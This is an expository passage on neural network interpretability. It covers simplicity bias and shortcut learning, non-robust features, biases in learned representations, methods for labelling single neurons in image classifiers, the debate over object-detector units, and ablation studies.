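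Probes show what information a network carries, so a second experiment measured which features a network relies on. The inputs were lists of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each list carried an easy feature, which a single weighted sum can extract, and the other half carried a hard feature based on "exclusive or", which needs a hidden layer. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when that one matched only 80% of the time. The network relied on the hard feature when the easy one predicted the label poorly, which shows that it could learn the hard feature from the 256 training examples.

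Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's complexity as the fewest straight pieces needed in a boundary that separates the classes using that feature alone. If one class has low values and the other has high values, one piece is enough. If the values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes, the boundary needs four pieces.

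The first dataset had one simple feature and 49 complex five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To test reliance on a feature, the researchers replaced its value in each test example with the value from a randomly chosen example. They scored the networks by AUC, which measures how well the outputs separate the classes, with 0.5 here meaning guessing and 1 meaning perfect separation. AUC fell to 0.5 when they randomised the simple feature but stayed at 1 when they randomised all 49 complex features. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones from the same amount of data and reached 100% accuracy.

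The team found the same pattern in images with a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, used only the digit. Yet GoogLeNet, when trained on the photographs alone, told the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

In another dataset, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature could give 100%. Small networks reached about 95% accuracy on the test data, but this fell to 50% when the team randomised the simple feature. The networks missed the last five points of accuracy because the simple feature was present.

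These results are more extreme than those of Hermann and Lampinen, whose networks shifted gradually from one feature to the other. Telling a zero from a one is also one of the easiest image classification tasks. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such studies used partly synthetic data because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature.

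"Simple" and "complex" also don't mean the same as "low-level" and "abstract". An "exclusive or" flips whenever one of its inputs changes, so it is hard to compute but has none of the tolerance to variation that makes a category abstract. Simplicity bias makes networks less likely to learn abstract categories only if those categories usually take more computation than the competing low-level cues. This is plausible for "dog" compared with "brown fur", but it is an untested assumption in these experiments.

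### Predictive features and available features

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two properties of features that earlier studies had often mixed together. Predictivity is how often a feature gives the right label on its own, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

For each example, they drew two numbers, z_s for a "shortcut" feature and z_c for a "core" feature. Both tended to be positive for one class and negative for the other. They then combined the numbers into an input of 100 values:

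x = a_s·w_s·z_s + a_c·w_c·z_c

Here w_s and w_c are fixed random directions, and a_s and a_c set the strength of each feature. Raising a_s makes the shortcut more prominent in the input without making it more informative.

Even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut to some extent, so the team measured only how much more the network used it. They defined a classifier's reliance as how closely its answers follow the shortcut minus how closely they follow the core feature. Shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the ideal classifier's.

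When each feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks relied too much on the stronger one. If the difference in strength was large enough, they favoured the stronger feature even when it was less predictive. This shortcut bias was greater in deeper networks and much smaller in networks without nonlinear neurons.

A mathematical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer gave a similar result. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features, but a network whose neurons turn negative totals into zero is more sensitive to the feature with the larger a·μ, where a is the feature's strength and μ is the distance between a class's average and zero. Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to μ of about 1.28 and 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature is about 1.24 times as strong as the other. The proof relies on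 several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size, so this threshold is only a rough guide to real networks.

In images, a feature's availability can depend on something as basic as size. The team put a circle and a square in each picture and let the colour of each carry one feature. ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger object, even when its colour was the less reliable guide to the class. This may partly explain why networks often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

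One experiment used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the experimenter controls how often the background matches the type of bird. The type of bird gave the right label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive of the label, ResNet-18 made many more mistakes on birds with mismatched backgrounds, a much larger increase than for an ideal classifier. Removing patches of the background or removing its colour reduced the mistakes.

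Predictivity and availability may be harder to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes a measure of availability that rises as a shortcut becomes more correlated with the label. On the Waterbirds dataset, the measure missed a second shortcut, which arose because most of the birds were land birds and which the network learned later.

### Larger networks and more data

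Larger networks don't necessarily have less simplicity bias. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) tested Chronos, a family of networks that forecast how a series of numbers will continue. The test compared the probabilities each network gave to a simple continuation and a complex one. The large version favoured the simple continuation more consistently than the smaller versions did.

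A network's design and training settings also affect how much it relies on shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) added artificial shortcuts to four sets of small images. Vision transformers relied on the shortcuts most and convolutional networks least. Higher learning rates, which mean larger adjustments at each training step, increased this reliance.

More training data might lead a network to learn a complex rule instead of a simpler, less accurate one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, which includes both the rule and a list of corrections for its mistakes. Suppose a simple rule is right 95% of the time and a complex one is always right. Correcting the simple rule's mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per example, so if the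 complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter total after about 3,500 examples.

On this account, a network would not switch to a complex cue if the simple one already predicts every label correctly, which fits the digit-and-photograph result. The networks that stopped at 95% might have switched with more data. But more data can also do harm, because a network may start to use complex cues that are unreliable outside the training set.

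The difficulty may persist in other cases. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports one set of experiments in which transformers trained on noisy versions of simple logical functions never came close to learning the true function. Recurrent networks, an older design, did no better in these experiments, so transformers' preference for simplicity is unlikely to be the only cause.

Experiments on constructed datasets show what training can favour when an easy feature predicts the label well. In a large collection of photographs, the easy features may fail often enough that the network has to learn harder ones, and SigLIP's score on the visual anagrams suggests that some networks do. Simplicity bias is therefore a reason to suspect that a particular deployed classifier uses a shortcut, but confirming it requires tests on that classifier.

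### Patterns that people cannot see

Some features that predict a label are invisible to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) calls a feature f useful if it correlates with the label y (+1 or −1), meaning that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the label after an adversary makes the worst small change to each image. It is non-robust if such changes can remove or reverse the correlation.

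To find out whether networks learn non-robust features, the team built a training set that looks mislabelled. They might adjust the pixels of a dog photograph slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat" even though it still looked like a dog. They chose the new labels at random in one version of the dataset and by a fixed rule in the other, such as labelling every dog "cat". They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

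| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives stronger evidence than random labels, even though its scores are lower. During training, both the visible dog and the faint pattern predict the label "cat", but in ordinary photographs they predict different labels. A network that had learned only the visible features would label real dogs as cats and get almost everything wrong. The network was right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. With random labels, a little visible information about the new class may leak into the altered images and raise the score.

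*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small pieces of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which would make them less strange than they first appear.

Non-robust features seem to be less useful outside supervised training, which is training with labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made versions of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They trained networks on each version in four ways, three of them self-supervised, and then used a probe to classify images from the networks' activations. With robust features, the probes kept at least 79% of the accuracy they had with the original images under all four training methods. With non-robust features, they kept as little as 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts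 specific to one kind of training.

An adversarial example alone does not prove that a network uses such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes changes that exploit a feature of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a quirk in one network's weights. The relabelling experiment is better evidence because a quirk of the first network would not help a new network classify ordinary photographs.

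Besides low-level features and abstract concepts, a classifier may use non-robust features that predict the label well but that people have no word for. A method that labels neurons with words would miss these features.

### Equal accuracy but unequal activations

In the experiments so far, networks could use different features to predict the same label. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) instead gave each feature its own output, so the network had to learn them all.

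Their basic network takes a list of ones and zeros and answers two questions. The easy question is whether one particular input is 1. The hard question is whether an odd number of four other inputs are 1. After training, the network answered both questions perfectly on new lists. The team then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained:

R² = 1 − Σ‖φ(xᵢ) − W·f(xᵢ)‖² / Σ‖φ(xᵢ)‖²

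Here φ(xᵢ) is the list of activations for input i and f(xᵢ) is the value of the feature, both with their averages subtracted. W gives the best linear prediction of the activations from the feature. R² is 1 if the feature explains all the variation in the activations and 0 if it explains none.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. Most of the layer's 64 neurons responded to the easy feature. Even the neurons that carried information about the hard feature usually responded more to the easy one.

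The gap arises partly because the network learns the easy feature first. When the team trained the network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. The gap also arises because a network can compute a hard feature through different intermediate steps, and its activations may vary with those steps rather than with the final answer. When the team trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

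The network relied on the feature for the hard question even though it accounted for little of the variance in activations. The team found the average difference in activations between inputs with and without a feature, then shifted the activations by positive or negative multiples of it. This could reverse every answer to the hard question without changing any answer to the easy one, and vice versa. Reversing the hard answers took a smaller change, as one would expect if that feature takes up less of the variance.

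This could mislead a survey of neurons. Suppose, for example, that a network with ten neurons in its last hidden layer sorts sounds into four equally common classes: loud alarms, quiet alarms, other loud sounds and other quiet sounds.

| Sound | Activation of each of neurons 1–8 | Activation of each of neurons 9–10 | Neuron 9 minus neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other quiet sound | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quiet alarm | 0 | 1 | 1 |
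| Other loud sound | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Loud alarm | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The output layer can read loudness from neuron 1 and the alarm category from the difference between neurons 9 and 1, so the network can classify every sound correctly. The network depends equally on both. Randomising either one inside the network would reduce accuracy from 100% to 50%.

Loudness explains about 95% of the total variance, and the alarm category about 5%. Loudness explains all the variance in neurons 1–8 and 80% of it in neurons 9 and 10. A survey that labeled each neuron only with the feature that best explained its activation would label all ten "loud" and miss the alarm category.

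Rare categories are at a further disadvantage. Lampinen and colleagues found that features present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the network was perfect on both.

The bias doesn't always favour the simple feature. When the team trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object, colour accounted for the most variance in plain convolutional networks, which learned it first. ResNets also learned colour first, but shape accounted for the most variance. Adding other objects to the picture shifted the ResNets' bias towards colour and texture. In the small networks, some training methods combined with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. A survey could therefore also understate reliance on simple features.

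It is unclear how large the error is in ordinary classifiers. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Thomas Fel and others on ResNets trained on ImageNet, where simple features also tended to matter more to the networks' decisions, although complex ones still contributed. In such networks, the number of neurons that respond to a feature may therefore be a better guide to how much the network relies on it than it is in the invented network.

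A bias in the activations can also make classifiers trained on them rely more on one feature than another. The team trained new classifiers on the small networks' activations, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the new classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. The same could happen when someone reuses a trained network for a new task.

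Experimenters usually use a survey or a similar analysis to choose which neurons to remove, so removing neurons does not automatically correct a biased survey. Lampinen and colleagues recommend characterising a network's behaviour as completely as possible and then checking which internal features account for it. In the invented network, loudness cannot explain how the classifier distinguishes quiet alarms from other quiet sounds, so a test on quiet sounds alone would show that the survey had missed something.

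## Labelling single neurons in image classifiers

The best-known claims that image classifiers contain concepts come from surveys of neurons, although a survey can miss features that a classifier depends on. In a survey, a researcher shows a trained network thousands of images, records which ones activate each neuron, and gives the neuron a label such as "snow" or "striped". The label describes what information the neuron carries but does not show whether the classifier uses it.

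The simplest way to label a unit is to collect the image patches that activate it most strongly (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) and decide by eye what they have in common. This is slow for thousands of units, and two people may disagree. A method called network dissection replaces human judgement with a score.

### Matching units to concepts

Bau and colleagues analysed a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units, each of which produces a 14 × 14 map of activations for an image. They enlarged each map to the size of the image and set a threshold for each unit that its activation exceeds at only 1% of positions across all the test images. The positions above this threshold are the unit's active region.

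A separate network, trained to outline things in photographs, marks which positions belong to each of 1,825 concepts. The program compares the unit's active region with every concept by computing intersection over union:

IoU = (positions in both the active region and the concept) / (positions in at least one of them)

The unit gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU, and the match counts only if the IoU is at least 4%.

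Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. These are counts of concepts, and several units may match the same one. Two layers earlier, units matched 28 object classes, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. The number of object classes nearly doubled while the number of colours stayed the same, so the network adds object-like units near the end without losing the simpler ones. *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (Bau, 2021) reports the same trend over whole networks, with simple textures dominating the early layers and objects appearing in the later ones.

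A unit's label can also change during training. According to the project page for *Network Dissection*, units first detect low-level patterns or visually simple concepts such as "road", and later detect more complex ones such as "car". In an object classifier retrained to recognise scenes, a "dog" unit became a "waterfall" unit.

### An airplane unit without airplane labels

Five of the 365 scene labels concern aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway). Photographs of these places don't always contain an airplane, yet the active region of unit 150 matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%.

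Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on ImageNet, which the network was not trained on. They counted an image as an airplane if the unit's highest activation was above 23.4. This rule separated ImageNet's two airplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane", from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplane images that the rule accepts and the share of other images that it rejects.

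This is good evidence that the unit carries information about airplanes, even in photographs from outside the training dataset, but weaker evidence that it represents an abstract concept. Photographs of airplanes also often share smooth metal, long straight edges and plain sky. A unit that responded mainly to sky would get a low IoU, because the sky lies outside the airplane's outline. But IoU does not distinguish a response to the airplane's shape from a response to its surface. Distinguishing them requires altered images, like those in the cue-conflict experiments.

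Object units don't seem to depend on scene labels, either. Bau and colleagues also dissected a network trained on unlabelled photographs to generate pictures of kitchens. In one middle layer, 19 units matched objects and 41 matched parts of objects. One unit in the generator matched windows, but the network often drew large windows without activating it, so other units could probably draw them too.

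### How good a 4% match is

A unit can pass the 4% test while missing nearly all of its concept. Suppose that a unit is active on 1% of positions, as the method requires, that a concept covers 5%, and that the two overlap on 0.24%. Then

IoU = 0.24 / (1 + 5 − 0.24) = 0.24 / 5.76 ≈ 4.2%

The unit passes, but it is active on less than 5% of the concept's area, and 76% of its active region lies outside that area. The match is still well above chance. If the active region were scattered at random, it would overlap the concept at 0.05% of positions, and the IoU would be about 0.8%.

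The fixed threshold also limits which concepts the method can find. If a concept covers more than 1% of positions, the highest possible IoU is 1% divided by the concept's coverage. A unit reaches this maximum when its whole active region lies inside the concept. A concept that covers more than 25% of positions therefore cannot reach an IoU of 4%. A concept that covers less than 0.04% of positions cannot reach it either, because the unit's active region is more than 25 times as large as the concept.

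Rare concepts get low scores even when a unit detects them fairly well. Suppose that airplanes cover 0.2% of the positions in the scene photographs and that a unit is active on 1% of positions. The highest possible IoU is then 20%. An IoU of 9.0% can look impressive, because the unit is active on about half of the total airplane area, or poor, because about 90% of its active region is not airplane. The true airplane coverage may be different.

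The outlines are rough. When tested against reference outlines, the network that drew them had a mean IoU of only 23.4% for objects, compared with 54.2% for materials. Its mistakes could easily lower the scores of good object units, so a unit with a low IoU may still be a good detector.

### How the list of concepts affects the labels

Network dissection can only assign labels from its list. The 2020 list had 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours, and no separate category for textures. About 98% of the labels were objects or parts. A unit that responded to a fine regular grid could only be labelled with an object, part, material or colour that happened to overlap with grids.

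An earlier version of the method used a concept list that included textures. Bau applied it to the fifth layer of AlexNet, whose units matched 72 concepts, including 32 objects and 25 textures such as "honeycombed" and "paisley". AlexNet is a different network, so this result doesn't show how many texture units VGG-16 has. But the later study's list left out textures, so its count of zero isn't evidence that VGG-16 has none.

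The VGG-16 units' labels are also less abstract than they seem from the totals. At least ten of the 51 "objects" are surfaces: ceiling, road, grass, earth, water, sidewalk, sea, field, floor and snow. Most of these have a characteristic colour or texture and no particular outline, so a unit could match them without information about shape. Of the 22 "parts", 19 are the top or bottom half of something, because Bau and colleagues had added the halves of every object to the list. A unit labelled "top of the sea" or "bottom of the sky" might just be responding to the horizon.

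A label can also be too general. Unit 208 in the same layer has the label "person, top half". Bau found that it responds to people wearing various kinds of hat in various poses, but not strongly to people without hats. "Hat" would have been a much better description, and more useful for understanding how the network might recognise a baseball field.

Despite these problems, single neurons match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Bau replaced the units in AlexNet's fifth layer with random weighted combinations of them, chosen so that the layer kept all its information. The number of matched concepts fell from 72 to 18, with objects falling from 32 to 5 and textures from 25 to 10.

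If concepts were spread evenly across the layer, random combinations should have done about as well as the original units. The result is therefore strong evidence that training aligns some features with individual neurons, objects more than textures. Carefully chosen combinations might still match concepts better than single neurons do, so the result doesn't show that neurons match them best. Random combinations also matched 18 concepts, which suggests that the 4% test is not very demanding.

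### Writing a description instead of choosing a label

A program can write a neuron's label instead of choosing it from a fixed list. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a method that describes each neuron in a short phrase. For example, one neuron in a scene classifier responds to patches of grass near animals but not to grass without animals nearby, a pattern that no list of single concepts would contain.

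MILAN first collects the 15 images that activate a neuron most and marks the regions where the neuron's activation is in its top 1%. Three paid volunteers per neuron described what these regions had in common, for about 20,000 neurons in total. The neurons came from seven networks, including classifiers, image generators and a network trained without labels.

The team used the answers to train two models. One estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would give description d for the set of regions E. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use that description for any neuron at all. MILAN generates 50 candidate descriptions and chooses the one with the highest value of

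log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose that "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.04 and 0.0001. "Animals" scores higher on the first term alone. With both terms (and natural logarithms), "animals" scores −1.70 and "grass near animals" scores −1.38, so MILAN selects the longer phrase.

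On four classifiers left out of its training data, MILAN's descriptions were closer to people's descriptions (similarity scores of 0.31 to 0.38) than network dissection's labels were (0.21 to 0.25). MILAN can also describe simple visual properties that are not on lists of objects, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". But it makes mistakes. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and it missed the cupcakes in a neuron that responded to both dog faces and cupcakes. Sometimes it gave a vague description, such as "similar color patterns", or described the background instead of the marked regions.

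The paper treats these scores as a basic check on the method, not as direct evidence that the descriptions are reliable. That caution is right because the human descriptions used for comparison came from the same 15 images. MILAN and the volunteers could agree perfectly about those images and both be wrong about how the neuron responds to others.

### The dispute over object detectors

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) show how much the strongest responses can mislead in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They ran all of ImageNet's training photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of about 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers. They compared several measures of selectivity on the same units.

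One measure, precision, is the share of a unit's most activating images that belong to a single class. Earlier researchers had used the top 60 images and called a unit an object detector if its precision was above 75%. Another measure compares averages:

CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_notA) / (μ_A + μ_notA)

Here μ_A is the unit's mean activation for images of class A, and μ_notA is its mean activation for all other images. CCMAS (class-conditional mean activity selectivity) is 0 if the means are equal and 1 if only class A activates the unit. The table shows that CCMAS and precision for the top 100 images can give completely different results.

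| Unit in AlexNet | CCMAS | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Output unit 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Layer fc7, unit 255 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Layer fc7, unit 31 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Layer fc6, unit 582 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Layer conv5, unit 0 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

A high CCMAS is poor evidence that a unit detects anything in particular. Many units in these layers output zero for most images, which makes μ_notA very small and CCMAS high for almost any class that activates the unit at all. One unit had a CCMAS of 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw", but the most common class among its top images was "orangutan", at 14%.

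Precision has a different weakness, because it doesn't count the images of a class that a unit misses. In AlexNet's layer fc6, 59 of the top 60 images for unit 1199 show a Monarch butterfly, which suggests that it detects them. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch photographs that AlexNet had correctly classified, and another 72 did not activate the unit at all. Lowering the threshold would include more butterflies but also many other images.

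To take both kinds of error into account, Gale and colleagues used informedness:

informedness = hit rate + correct-rejection rate − 1

The hit rate is the share of butterflies above the threshold, and the correct-rejection rate is the share of other images below it. A perfect detector scores 1, and a unit that carries no information about the class scores 0. The best hidden unit in the study, another one for Monarch butterflies, scored 0.91. Despite this high score, Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above its threshold were not Monarch butterflies. Their other figures imply that the share was at most about 98%, but this difference hardly affects the conclusion that most of those images showed something else.

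No hidden unit responded more to every image of one class than to any image of another class. The closest was unit 255 in layer fc7, but only 8% of Monarch butterfly images activated it more than every image from the other classes did.

Gale and colleagues also tested 49 units that network dissection had labelled "bus", from a VGG-16 and two GoogLeNets. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 showed buses. For every unit, fewer than 60 of the 100 images that activated it most showed buses. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU for buses had no bus images in its top 100.

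Some of these units were better. Of the 100 images that most activated one unit in the VGG-16, 53 were of buses, compared with the 0.3 expected by chance. The unit's average activation was about ten times as high for buses as for other images. It clearly carries a lot of information about buses, even if it also responds to other things.

In a separate experiment, a program generated 100 images that strongly activated each unit, and at least five people judged whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. They had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. For 4.3% of the units in layer conv5 and 3.1% of those in layer fc6, at least 80% of the judges saw an object. The figure was only 59.3% for output units, which do stand for objects, so the method misses many real object units. These misses cannot explain the whole difference, so most hidden units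 in AlexNet probably don't respond to one nameable object.

### Whether a partial detector is good enough

The airplane unit has the same problem with false alarms. Bau and colleagues report only its balanced accuracy, so this estimate assumes that its hit rate and correct-rejection rate are both 85.6%. Two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. With equal numbers of images in each class, for every 1,000 images the unit would correctly flag about 1.7 (2 × 0.856) and falsely flag about 144 (998 × 0.144), so only about one alarm in 85 would be right.

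That is nearly six times better than picking images at random, but still too low to be useful for finding airplanes. The figure is low mostly because airplanes are rare. A detector for one class in a thousand must correctly reject well over 99% of images from other classes for most of its detections to be right, and a balanced accuracy of 85.6% falls far short of that.

A hidden unit doesn't have to detect airplanes on its own, because later layers can combine it with other units. Suppose that three units have the rates assumed for the airplane unit and make their mistakes independently, and that a later neuron responds only when all three are active. That neuron would detect 63% of airplanes, and about 30% of the images it responded to would contain airplanes, compared with 1% for a single unit. Real units in the same layer probably make many of the same mistakes, so the improvement would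 be smaller. Still, weak detectors can be useful parts of a good classifier.

This reply works, but accepting it means giving up part of the original claim. If the network needs several units to identify an airplane, the pattern across those units represents the category, rather than any single unit. The units might also be responding to wings, tails and engines, in which case the network is still adding up cues, though larger ones than edges and colours. Gale and colleagues accept that how selective a unit must be to count as an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They think the units respond to unknown features that are weakly correlated with an object category. Labels assigned by eye, such as "Monarch butterfly", hide the difference between responding to such features and detecting the object.

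Some networks do learn units that respond to every member of one category and to nothing else. Gale and colleagues, who include Jeffrey Bowers, cite his earlier work on small recurrent networks. Units that were perfectly selective for a letter or word appeared when the network had to hold several words in memory at once, but not when it learned them one at a time. Bowers proposes that overlapping patterns for several words would blend together, and that dedicated units prevent this. An image classifier that gives one label per picture needs such units less. But the recurrent networks were much smaller, which could explain the difference instead.

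### Testing labels on new images

If a label is right, new images of the thing it names should activate the neuron. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests this automatically. It uses a text-to-image model to generate images from the label, runs them through the network, and compares the neuron's activations with those for a control set of ordinary photographs. One of its scores, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen control image does.

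They checked the test on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. In ResNet-18, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 and random labels 0.47. In DenseNet-161, another convolutional network, the figures were 0.99 and 0.44. Generated images activated the output neurons slightly more than real photographs of the same class did.

Kopf and colleagues used the test to compare labelling methods and found that label quality varied widely, with labels generally less accurate for lower layers than for higher ones. This matters for the dispute about low-level features because such features should be most common in lower layers. A survey may label a "dog" unit well and a unit for a certain kind of curved edge badly. The difference in accuracy may be partly due to the test itself, since an image generator is likely to draw a dog more reliably than an isolated edge.

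A good score also doesn't mean that the label is complete. Any unit with an informedness of 0.82 for a class has an AUC of at least 0.82 for that class. The Monarch butterfly unit in layer fc6 would therefore score well on a test like this with real photographs, even though most of the images that activate it above its best threshold show something else. Kopf and colleagues test whether the named thing activates the neuron, while Gale and colleagues also test what else does, so a unit can pass one test and fail the other.

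### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

The strongest evidence that a single neuron can represent an abstract concept comes from a convolutional version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to photographs of a person dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character, and images of the written word "spider". Other neurons respond similarly to photographs, drawings and names of particular people.

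A photograph and a written word share almost no texture, outline or local shape. These neurons therefore can't be explained the way a "dog" or "airplane" unit usually is, as responding to a visual feature that most examples share. By the invariance test described earlier, they are much more abstract than anything network dissection found in VGG-16.

It is less clear how far the abstraction extends. A neuron could learn separate cues for the costume, the drawing style and the letters, and respond to any of them. It would then respond to those three kinds of image, but perhaps not to a fourth. The Spider-Man neuron also responds to real spiders, which suggests that its response depends on association as much as on category membership.

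These neurons probably result largely from CLIP's training. Captions name the same person or character whether the image is a photograph, a drawing or a poster, so the network benefits from representing them alike. A classifier trained on ImageNet has no such captions, and little in its training rewards connecting a picture with a written name, so ResNet-50 may not contain similar neurons.

Training on images and text together may not be necessary, however. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) connected an image network to a language model trained only on text. They left the language model unchanged and trained a single linear layer between the two. The layer's outputs could not be read as descriptions of the image. The language model translated them into words, and the team traced part of this translation to individual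 neurons inside it.

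## Removing neurons from image classifiers

Ablation, or removing a neuron, tests whether a classifier relies on that neuron, which a label for what the neuron responds to can't show. The first large ablation test seemed to show that neurons that respond mainly to one class are no more important than others, but people still disagree about how to interpret the result.

### Average accuracy and single classes

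Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They used CCMAS, described earlier, to measure each neuron's selectivity for the class that activated it most on average. They then set neurons to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error on test images rose.

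In the digit network, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. In the ResNet-50, removing selective neurons did no more damage than removing unselective ones. DeepMind (2018), where the team worked, concluded that highly selective neurons "are no more important than non-selective neurons".

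The negative correlation came almost entirely from the early layers. Later layers, where object-like units are most common, showed no correlation. Gale and colleagues showed that CCMAS can be high for a neuron that detects nothing in particular, and a bad measure could hide a real relationship. But Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, so the choice of measure is probably not the whole explanation.

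Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing a single unit affected accuracy on each class. One unit in the last convolutional layer of their AlexNet, which sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene, responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

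Both teams were right, because they measured different things. Every class had the same number of test images, so overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies. The losses on youth hostels and bedrooms lower that average by (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 points. If removing another unit lowered every class's accuracy by 0.1 points, overall accuracy would fall by the same amount. Zhou and colleagues reproduced the earlier finding that removing selective units does less damage to overall accuracy, but they also found that it does more damage to whichever class suffers most.

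With 365 classes, the largest drop in accuracy might be sizeable partly by chance. To check this, the team removed random weighted combinations of units instead of single units, and the worst drops were smaller. They also trained a simple program to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each class, which class would suffer most without it. The program was right for 38% of units from networks it had not seen. This is far better than blind guessing, but it means a unit's selectivity is only a rough guide to what the network uses it for.

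Removal also can't show whether a network needs selective neurons in the first place, since it damages a network that trained with those neurons in place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training instead. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity. This penalty cut the average selectivity of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about two percentage points. It also raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on a small version of ImageNet by over two points. The team also checked whether the selectivity had moved into weighted combinations of neurons, and found that it mostly hadn't.

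A classifier can therefore do well without class-selective neurons, even though ordinary classifiers have them and removing them lowers accuracy on particular classes. This doesn't settle whether classifiers use abstract concepts, because selectivity here means selectivity for the output classes. Concepts such as "bed" and "snow" are not among the 365 scene classes, and Morcos and colleagues said they had not measured selectivity for features of that kind.

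### The ski-resort test

Bau and colleagues measured how much each scene class depends on individual units in a VGG-16 scene classifier whose units they had labelled. For each class, they removed the 512 units of the last convolutional layer one at a time and ranked them by how much their removal hurt the network's classification of that class. The four most important units for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

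They then removed groups of units and measured balanced accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where chance is 50%. They ranked the units on training images and tested the removals on other images, so the drops in accuracy don't just reflect luck in the ranking.

| Units in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on ski resorts against other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
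|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not reported |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| With only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

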